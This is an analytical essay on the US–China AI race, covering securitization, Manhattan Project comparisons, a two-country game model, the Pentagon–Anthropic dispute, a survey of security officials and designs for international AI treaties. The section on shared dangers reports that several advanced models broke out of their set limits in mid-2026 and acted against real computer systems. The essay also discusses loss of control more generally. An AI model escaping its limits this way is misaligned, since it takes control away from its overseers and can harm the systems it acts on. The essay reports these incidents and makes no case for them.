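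Aschenbrenner's argument also implies that China would have a reason to strike early. If superintelligence could disable nuclear forces, a country losing the race might attack its rival's data centres before the rival built it. He acknowledged that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Hatz describes, suggest that this threat could restrain both sides, because each would expect the other to sabotage any attempt at dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It might keep the peace, but two nuclear powers would be constantly preparing to attack each other's computers.

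China might see the deal that Aschenbrenner wanted to offer it after winning the race as unfair. Hatz cites Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They warn that a rival will not find an arrangement fair if it makes another country's lead permanent. Aschenbrenner expected China to accept because it would have no choice, but that also gives China a strong reason to avoid ending up in that position.

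### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the idea of a national programme received official support from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress set up to advise it on relations with China. The first of 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for the leading AI companies, and it wanted the defence secretary to give the industry's supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for military orders, which obliges suppliers to fill them before other customers' orders.

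Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover", and mentioned the space race and the Apollo programme. Critics complained that the commission had given little evidence that China was running a comparable programme.

Congress did not set up the programme, but the comparison became popular. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The order that created Trump's Genesis Mission also invoked the original Manhattan Project.

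Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, object to such comparisons because building a bomb or landing on the moon is a project with an end, whereas a country has to keep adopting AI in its schools, factories and armed forces for decades (CNAS, 2025). The country with the best model might still lose to one that put slightly worse models to better use. Aschenbrenner could reply that this holds only until AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

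Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can support international control as well as a race. Gibbons notes that advocates of international control also draw on nuclear history, for example by proposing an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hatz finds that the comparison makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments seriously considered giving up national control of atomic energy in the 1940s.

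A secret national programme would also tend to expand. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run one, warned that components from China could contain hidden means of sabotage. Replacing them with American parts would take years. Security officials' own precautions would therefore delay the programme they wanted, whereas in the pessimistic argument these officials make everything go faster.

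### A game with two countries

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when two countries would race even though both would be better off if neither did. The numbers that follow are made up for illustration. Each country chooses to hold back or to race without knowing what the other will do, and a higher number means a better result for that country.

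| What happens | Result for a country that sees no shared danger | Result for a country that fears the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | −2 |
| Both race | 1 | −1.5 |

A country that sees no shared danger does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Two such countries will both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

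Now suppose both governments fear a catastrophe that would reduce each one's payoff by 10. They put its probability at 20% if one country races and 25% if both do, so the expected loss is 2 or 2.5. Racing alone is now worth only 2, so a government that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back as well. But if the rival is going to race, racing still gives −1.5, which is slightly better than the −2 from holding back.

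The choice therefore depends on trust. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 2*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is greater than one-third.

Fear of the technology has made restraint possible, but only because both governments are afraid. If one of them sees no danger, it will race whatever the other does. The other, knowing this, will race too, because a payoff of −1.5 is better than −2. In this model, a warning about AI that convinces Washington but not Beijing changes neither country's behaviour.

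Fear of the rival has the opposite effect. Suppose each government also believes that a country left behind will fall under the other's control, and counts this as a further loss of 5. Holding back alone is then worth −7, so restraint makes sense only if the rival is more than about 85% likely to hold back too. Each government fears the technology as much as before, but must trust its rival much more before it holds back. This is roughly what Sears expects when concern for the nation overrides concern for humanity.

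Whether to race also depends heavily on how much danger a second racer adds. If the probability of catastrophe rose from 20% to 40% when both countries raced, instead of to 25%, both racing would be worth −3. Without the extra fear of being left behind, holding back would then be best whatever the rival did. A government therefore has much more reason to stay out if it thinks its own programme would double the danger than if it expects its rival to cause a disaster anyway.

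Real governments choose more than once, can watch each other and can choose a pace between stopping and racing. Hatz describes a more detailed model by Stafford and colleagues that includes uncertainty about who will finish first. They find that races are particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched, and that spending on safety can increase the overall risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

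### Safety rules as help for China

AI companies have done much to spread the idea that restraint means defeat. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight in order to win. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Google also wrote to the White House, arguing that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. A month earlier, Vice President Vance told a Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

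Other technology leaders were blunter. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* the day after attending Trump's inauguration to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI sold its services to the armed forces. Marc Andreessen, an investor in many AI companies, argued in an essay against safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese domination.

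These people clearly stood to gain from their claims, which is a reason to check the claims but does not make them false. OpenAI's chief executive had also signed the extinction statement in 2023, so his company had by then used both the extinction framing and the China framing. The China framing is more useful to a company that wants money and freedom from regulation.

The race argument has had mixed success in Washington. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose to China. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and President Trump later tried to discourage state rules by executive order. Members of both parties still drafted stricter rules in 2026.

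Abiri tests the argument on its own terms by asking whether deregulation would make a country safer. To do so, it would have to produce a lasting lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. In Abiri's view, a country would be accepting permanent dangers, such as wider access to biological weapons, for an advantage of a few months. Abiri also doubts that rules slow innovation much, and gives environmental standards some of the credit for the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. This example is less convincing, because both companies also benefited from generous subsidies. Someone who believes a few months could be decisive would see the shrinking gap as a reason to hurry.

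### The Pentagon's strategy and its quarrel with Anthropic

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. Its head, Pete Hegseth, told senior commanders that the aim was "Military AI Dominance" and described the change in warfare as a race. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the department now considers moving too slowly a greater risk than moving imperfectly. This is the best evidence for the steps in which security agencies take over and speed comes before caution.

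Hegseth also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless the requirement comes from a statute, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Securitization theory would predict that rules are set aside, but here laws passed by Congress still apply. That offers limited protection, because much military policy is set by internal directives instead of statutes. These include the department's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, which requires human judgement over the use of force.

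Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, had warned of such a change. Their 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argues that talk of an arms race and of extinction has let AI developers decide how much risk everyone else should accept. It contrasts this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later studied nuclear power safety. Starr proposed that a nuclear power programme should cause no more than 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people accept in daily life. He thought experts should measure a risk and leave the public and its representatives to decide whether to take it.

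Starr did this work during the Cold War, so an arms race does not force a country to abandon its safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they treat warnings of extinction and calls for military AI as parts of one campaign. Anthropic's leaders have warned of extinction, but the company soon fell out with the Pentagon over military uses of AI.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed in early 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which restricted the use of Claude within the Pentagon and by contractors in their Pentagon work. Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight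 to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

The Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against one. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering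 a further appeal. Four days later it joined the other large AI companies in signing the White House accord on safety.

The dispute gives the pessimists some support, since the Pentagon responded to a supplier's request for restraint by treating the supplier as a danger. But most defence ministries would object if a contractor told them which lawful operations they could carry out, whether or not they were in a race. Elected governments also have a better claim than company executives to make such decisions. And the two courts that examined the Pentagon's security claim reached different conclusions, which suggests ordinary legal checks were still working.

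### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range nuclear missiles much faster than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded, partly from satellite photographs, that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union responded with a large programme of its own, so the mistaken fear helped to create a real Soviet lead in long-range land-based missiles by about 1970.

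Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that Americans are making a similar mistake, and that people who say China would win if the United States slowed down misjudge what China can do.

Measurements of AI models suggest a closer contest. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 within a few per cent of the best American ones. In April, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. However, popularity partly reflects low prices, and a country can produce good models but lack the chips to run them at very large scale. The missile gap was also easier to settle than the question of who leads in AI, because photographs could show how many launchers existed.

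Racing might not widen the gap anyway. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, published an argument that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too, because knowledge leaks. Google's researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Companies have since become more secretive, but they still lose employees to competitors, and outsiders can learn a lot from a model on sale.

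If the American lead is large, the United States has room for some caution. If it is small after years of rapid development, further racing may not enlarge it much. The case for racing therefore depends mainly on whether a lead of a few months could be decisive. Asia Society doubts that it could, noting that the most popular model in one programming tool changed almost every month in 2025. But turnover among the leading companies in a software market doesn't show what would happen if one country's AI began to do nearly all of its own research.

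The evidence that China is responding in kind is also mixed. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of government priorities. China's armed forces seem more worried. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, describes a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies. The review found that military researchers fear American AI could help locate and destroy China's nuclear missiles. Aschenbrenner had predicted much the same ability two years earlier.

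A country with that fear might build more missiles, prepare to launch them sooner or seek an agreement. The studies do not show which China's leaders prefer, and military researchers everywhere tend to write about threats. The researchers were also reacting to what American AI might be able to do, so milder speeches in Washington would not reassure them if the technology kept improving.

### Which came first, the rivalry or the rhetoric?

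American officials already saw China as a rival before the statement warning of extinction from AI. A speaker in a discussion at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, dates this view to the Trump administration's strategy documents of 2017 and 2018, and sees continuity in Biden's strategies of 2022. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the Pentagon set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018. The chip controls of October 2022 also preceded the extinction statement.

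The extinction warning therefore cannot have started the race, though it may have intensified it. Hatz finds that most scholars reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI has so many civilian uses, but accept that there could be an arms race in military AI. Competition also has other causes. Governments compete for prestige, as they did in the race to the moon, and companies such as OpenAI and Google would compete for customers and investors even if nobody had called AI a threat to survival.

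Zhang and Dafoe's experiment produced little evidence that warnings about AI make the public more eager to race, but its respondents were ordinary citizens, and the pessimistic argument is mostly about officials. The existing rivalry is also less reassuring than it seems, because Sears blames such rivalry for the failure of warnings made on humanity's behalf.

A rival's programme may also be a real threat. Aschenbrenner pointed to China's mass detention of Uyghurs, its suppression of Hong Kong and its ambitions towards Taiwan, and argued that a government with that record should not be the first to have superintelligence. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, traces the technological competition to opposed ideas of how the world should be organized. It adds that China has often ignored its obligations under trade agreements while enjoying the benefits. In the two-country game,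 this amounts to saying that the chance of China holding back is less than one-third, in which case even a government that is terrified of AI should race.

Trade is an imperfect guide, though, because a country that breaks a trade rule gains at others' expense, while one that loses control of a dangerous AI system may be among the first victims. The Soviet Union's secret germ weapons are a more worrying precedent, because it built them even though they could harm its own citizens, and they did. These examples are reasons to demand good ways to check compliance, but they don't show that China would refuse an agreement that included them.

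*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) is a reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had warned that AI might escape human control and that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances also matter, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant. A supporter of the race can answer that uncertainty is a reason to stay ahead, as it was in 1942, when Roosevelt's advisers could not be sure that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

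### Can security agencies impose caution?

Aschenbrenner saw military involvement as a source of caution as well as speed. He did not trust start-ups to slow down under commercial pressure, or a chief executive to command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. A government, he argued, would bring courts, a chain of command and generals trained to refuse illegal orders, though he was not confident that the government would do the job well. Gibbons thinks that nuclear analogies often mislead, but also worries about a single company head making decisions that could harm millions of people. He wants to give the government time to deal with the dangers.

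Nuclear history provides some support, since security agencies have been better at keeping weapons under control than at deciding to have fewer of them. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could fire them without a code. The locks made an unauthorized launch less likely but did not reduce the number of weapons. Kennedy's order came seventeen years after Hiroshima, when the United States already had more than 20,000 warheads.

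Two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, want to let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt the most advanced AI models. Kristoffersen and Mailyn Fidler (2026) describe their bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*. The sponsors of the rival FRONTIER Act, which would also rely on independent auditors, argue that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Fidler and Kristoffersen also warn that the word "cybersecurity" can replace thinking about difficult choices.

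An agency's instructions probably matter more than its name. Hegseth's board exists to remove obstacles to military AI, so its members will look for rules to waive. An official responsible for preventing a disaster would have reason to look for models to stop. But the secretary of homeland security works for the president, and a president who believes China is months behind may not want anyone to stop a model.

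## Could the security framing help to win binding international limits on AI?

A president who refuses to stop an American model while China continues might still accept a limit that stops both countries' models. People who hope the security framing will lead to a treaty start from this possibility.

Supporters of the security framing expect it to win the attention of leaders first. Officials can agree on technical standards, but only a head of government can promise to give up something the armed forces want. Supporters then expect alarm to make leaders willing to discuss terms they would otherwise reject. Letting foreign inspectors into a company's data centre would be absurd in an ordinary trade agreement, but less so if the alternative might be a catastrophe. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect securitization to widen the range of policies that the public will tolerate. Finally, the framing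 gives leaders a selfish reason to agree. A pandemic engineered with AI's help would cross borders, so even a government that cares only about its own citizens has an interest in what developers do elsewhere.

Arms control gives this argument some support. The Soviet Union resisted foreign inspectors for most of the Cold War. In 1987 it signed a treaty with the United States that eliminated a class of land-based missiles, and American inspectors then spent thirteen years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk. Rival powers can therefore accept intrusive terms. But Reagan and Gorbachev were becoming less afraid of each other at the time, and the two countries kept submarine missiles that could hit many of the same targets, so alarm alone probably would not have been enough.

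### Protecting others by accident

Buzan and Wæver distinguish negative and positive links between countries' security concerns. The link is negative if each country sees the other as the threat, so that whatever one does to feel safer alarms the other. It is positive if they fear the same thing and want to protect the same thing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that a government protecting itself from a shared danger may also protect other countries without meaning to.

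In their first example, the American government fears that terrorists will use AI to design a biological weapon. It orders AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and it requires companies that sell custom-made DNA to check what their customers are buying. A group planning to attack Paris or Shanghai would face the same obstacles if it used the same models and suppliers. France and China would gain protection without paying for it or negotiating it.

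This protection has gaps, because a terrorist needs only one supplier who does not check orders and one capable model without safeguards. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) quotes a biosecurity organization's finding that 94% of countries have no national oversight of research with both peaceful and harmful uses. Once the United States has paid for its own checks, these gaps give it a reason to want everyone else to check too, so a national measure leads towards a treaty only if it works badly on its own.

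In the second example, the American government could require companies to guard their models' weights better so that China, a rival, cannot copy them. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The government has a motive, since Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Better security would also keep the weights from terrorists and criminals, and it might make an uncontrolled acceleration of AI less likely. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count these effects as benefits to humanity.

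Protecting model weights from theft is less likely to lead to a treaty. China would share the benefits, but it is unlikely to feel protected by a measure meant to keep it out. Chinese companies also publish the weights of some of their best models, which terrorists can download without stealing anything. And a government that has just closed its companies' laboratories to foreigners will be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors.

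Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think it may be reasonable for states to act at home first, since a government can direct its own agencies more easily than it can organize a negotiation. They say states gave up biological weapons for national reasons before negotiating a ban on them. That is true of the United States, but the Soviet Union signed the ban without giving up its programme.

### Which dangers do rivals share?

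Misuse by terrorists and criminals fits the hopeful argument best. Almost every government wants to be the only body able to use large-scale force in its territory, and AI could give small groups that power. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at a small American drug company used AI to search for poisonous molecules and within hours had 40,000 candidates, many predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make the molecules, and making and spreading a poison is harder than designing one. Governments have agreed on binding rules against such groups before, in Resolution 1540.

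The fit is worse where governments use private groups. A state that tolerates criminal hackers because they attack its enemies has less interest in restraining them. Rules against terrorists also require little of the great powers, which could accept every such rule and still develop their own AI as fast as they liked.

In principle, rival countries fully share the danger of losing control over AI, because a system that nobody can control is no use even to the country that built it. In July and August 2026, several advanced models broke out of the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of such incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot, so both the United States and China have had a warning at home.

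But leaders have to believe the warning, and in the two-country game it changed nothing if only one government believed it. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi says that the technology must develop under human control. A government may also trust its own engineers and worry only about the other side's. An AI system might escape control while its developers are still building or testing it, so rules on selling or using finished models would come too late. An effective limit would have to cover work inside the great powers' own laboratories.

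The argument is weakest when the threat is a rival's advantage, since one side gains what the other loses. But even in this case, Emery-Xu and colleagues think verified limits might be achievable, and easiest to agree on before any country is far ahead. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. A government that cannot tell whether it will win or lose an AI race may likewise prefer rules that protect the loser.

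Sears expected agreement to be harder when the ranking of the great powers is unsettled. The two views can both be right if the effect depends on the kind of uncertainty. Two governments that don't know who will win can both see a limit as insurance, whereas a government that is ahead and sees a challenger catching up knows what it would give up by accepting one. The small gap between American and Chinese models could put the two governments in either position, depending on what each expects to happen next.

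### What American security officials fear

Security officials would negotiate or enforce many of these limits, so it matters which danger they have in mind. The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is the best evidence on this. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute. IST invited 350 people, and 111 took part between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of those who took part, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and their median length of service was ten years.

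When IST asked for the three greatest threats that AI poses to American security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, and 39% included people gradually ceding decisions to AI. The first answer covers AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons, but it groups misuse by terrorists, the danger best suited to international cooperation, with misuse by the Chinese government, the danger least suited to it.

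Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, although the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. About a quarter thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

The report highlights the finding that 61% put the risk of such a catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. This figure covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, so it represents about 34 of the 111. About nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, and some of them may have thought the risk barely tolerable.

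Respondents also supported firm rules on what AI may do:

| Proposed rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not control nuclear command systems on its own | 89% |
| AI must not start military action on its own that could escalate between states | 70% |
| AI must not conduct cyber operations on its own | 67% |
| AI must not kill without human authorization | 56% |

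The most popular rule would also require armed forces to give up the least, because few generals want a computer to decide whether to start a nuclear war. Support was much lower for limits on weapons and cyber operations, where speed might win a battle. All five rules concern how armed forces use AI, so the answers are weak evidence about support for limits on developing it.

More than a third of respondents were extremely concerned about the lack of international norms for military AI. No one gave the top rating to any other diplomatic risk on the list, a result so odd that the design of the question may be partly responsible. In written comments, some respondents wanted to win the competition, while others wanted to move resources into arms control. Most respondents (54%) expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% expected the risk to fall.

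The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) recruited people through its own networks, so the sample probably overrepresents people who already worry about AI. Its partner, the Future of Life Institute, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. All the respondents were based in the United States, and Chinese officials may think differently. But IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* points out that the loss-of-control incidents all came after the survey closed, so concern may have grown since. The survey is good evidence that some security officials fear AI as well as China, but it gives no reason to think they would let Chinese inspectors into an American laboratory.

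### Two designs for an agreement

The more ambitious of two well-developed proposals comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a treaty that would set out shared aims and leave detailed obligations to later agreements called protocols. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a general convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later.

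The first AI protocol would deal with safety and security, and would sort AI systems into four levels:

- Low risk: no international rules.
- Higher risk: licences based on common safety standards.
- Very high risk: only an international laboratory may develop and run the system.
- Extreme risk: nobody may develop the system until adequate safety measures exist.

A council would make the political decisions, a scientific commission would advise it, and an agency would set standards and check compliance. A separate body would settle disputes.

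Cass-Beggs and colleagues appeal directly to self-interest, arguing that governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe unless they cooperate. *AI National Security Scenarios*, another report from the same CIGI programme, urges governments to act immediately because of the scale of the security risks.

The proposed laboratory resembles the authority that the Acheson-Lilienthal report recommended putting in charge of atomic energy, and it faces the same problem, because the United States and China would have to hand over their most valuable work to a body that neither controlled. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that a core group of countries could adopt the protocol first and others could join later. That would be easier to negotiate, but if either the United States or China stayed out, the group would be restraining itself while a leading developer carried on.

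Emery-Xu and colleagues list arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and find no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The 1967 treaty against putting nuclear weapons in space banned something that neither superpower much wanted. The 1972 treaty on missile defences restricted systems that did not work well, and the United States left it once those systems looked more promising.

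Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore see more precedent for a scheme they call NPT+, after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few countries would keep the most advanced AI and agree on norms for its use. The rest would forgo it in return for a share of its benefits, for example by using models over the internet without receiving the weights. The United States and China would not have to inspect each other closely, and neither would lose its position. They think such a scheme may be a necessary foundation, but that it is too early to say which form of control is most feasible.

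NPT+ would help against terrorists, because fewer countries would have systems that could leak. It would do much less about loss of control, since the members could go on racing one another. The nuclear powers eventually had little reason to build more warheads, because each could already destroy the other after suffering an attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not know whether AI will reach a similar plateau. If every improvement brings a further advantage, the members will keep taking risks even under a treaty that keeps everyone else out.

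### Which rules need an emergency?

Many of the measures in these proposals resemble things that governments already require of other industries.

| Obligation | Closest precedent | Does it need an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs and safety tests | Reporting by drug and aircraft makers | No |
| Check orders for DNA | Banks' checks on suspicious customers | No |
| Protect model weights from theft | Security rules for nuclear power stations | Probably not |
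| Obtain a licence before release | Approval of new medicines | Probably not |
| Admit international inspectors to company data centres | Inspections of chemical plants under the 1993 ban on chemical weapons | Perhaps |
| Keep below a limit on AI that also covers the armed forces | Treaties limiting nuclear missiles, which left large arsenals in place | Probably |
| Hand the most dangerous research to an international body | None; the atomic plan of 1946 failed | Almost certainly |

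Ordinary diplomacy can also produce binding law on AI. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, an organization of 46 states that promotes human rights, opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI. Countries that join must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. However, they need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. The negotiators thus got a treaty without presenting AI as an emergency by leaving out the activities that governments would find hardest to limit.

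The first four obligations in the table could begin as national laws, which governments could later align. A treaty would add a legal duty to keep the rules, but the rules themselves would be familiar. The hopeful argument matters most for the last three obligations, because no minister for industry or consumer protection could agree to them. These three also have the weakest historical record.

### What governments have put in writing

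The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, chaired by Britain. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported a new UN body for AI and called for a binding ban by 2026 on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Russia's representative questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI and wanted experts to debate it elsewhere first.

The Council held further high-level meetings on AI in December 2024 and September 2025. At the second, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to bring AI under central control. None of the three meetings produced a resolution. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a rule that would restrict their own AI.

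The United States and China have made more progress with each other. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement rather than a treaty, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the written accounts that the two governments published after Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The two countries set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The quoted passages contain no limit on AI, do not define an incident and do not oblige either country to report one. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the governments agreed to speed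 up work on military crisis communications.

The two governments could not agree on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and used it in the American text. The English version of the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout the same passage.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement in principle but gave no details of the guardrails. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), was more modest. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account lists a plan for the wider relationship among the things the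 two sides agreed, but presents the call on AI as Xi's view.

The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a more specific account, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024, but no written statement from the talks includes it. "Involved" could also mean anything from approving each strike to switching on a system that then chooses its own targets.

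Trump's other remarks and actions that week were unfavorable to binding limits. At the summit he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Shortly before the meeting, his administration had also tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw this as a threat to the improvement in relations.

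These talks may still lead to binding limits. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their first direct hotline. Less than two months later, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty was a real limit, although it allowed underground tests, which all three continued. The incident channel of 2026 is a similar first step, but the leaders have not announced negotiations on anything like the test ban. Campaigners behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines had asked for a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and with less than a month left, governments are far from one.

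### Can agencies that keep secrets allow inspections?

The security framing brings in the agencies with the most to hide. Unlike a missile, a cyber weapon may stop working once inspectors have seen it, because it depends on a weakness that the victim will repair after learning of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to resist monitoring for this reason. The American test that decides which models need government attention is also secret. If a treaty used a similar test, American officials would have to show China at least part of it to prove they were complying.

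Inspection also has to be fast. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that other countries must be able to discover a breach and stop it before the cheat gains a decisive advantage. If discovery takes *d* months, stopping the programme takes *s* and the cheat needs *b*, the agreement is safe only if

*d* + *s* < *b*

Suppose a secret programme takes twelve months, inspectors would find it after four, and governments would need five more to stop it. Governments would then have three months to spare. If better methods cut the programme to six months, it would finish before governments could stop it, even if inspectors found it just as quickly.

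Better methods would also weaken any fixed limit on computing power. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a computer vision model halves every six months. At that rate, the same result would need only a sixteenth as much after two years, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

AI chips make limits on AI easier to enforce. They are physical objects, few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies machines that all of those companies need. Governments could keep a register of the chips and watch for large concentrations of them. Some researchers are also exploring whether large training runs could require digital keys from several governments, just as some nuclear weapons need two people to launch them. But each government would want to examine such a lock before trusting it, and what it learned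 might help it break the lock.

Private companies currently build most advanced AI, which also makes limits easier to enforce. Governments can inspect and fine a company more easily than they can inspect one another's armed forces. Emery-Xu and colleagues think an ambitious system of checks might be possible if companies stayed in the lead, but they expect governments to become more involved. Treating AI as a matter of national survival would probably speed that up and make compliance harder to check.

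Urgency is also hard to maintain. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and its allies replaced their Cold War limits on technology sales with a looser system, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Companies want to sell, governments want to do favours for friendly states, and both press harder for exceptions when the danger seems smaller. Leaders could set up permanent institutions while they are still alarmed, as the Security Council did with its rules on terrorist financing, but the emergency rules would then be hard to end.

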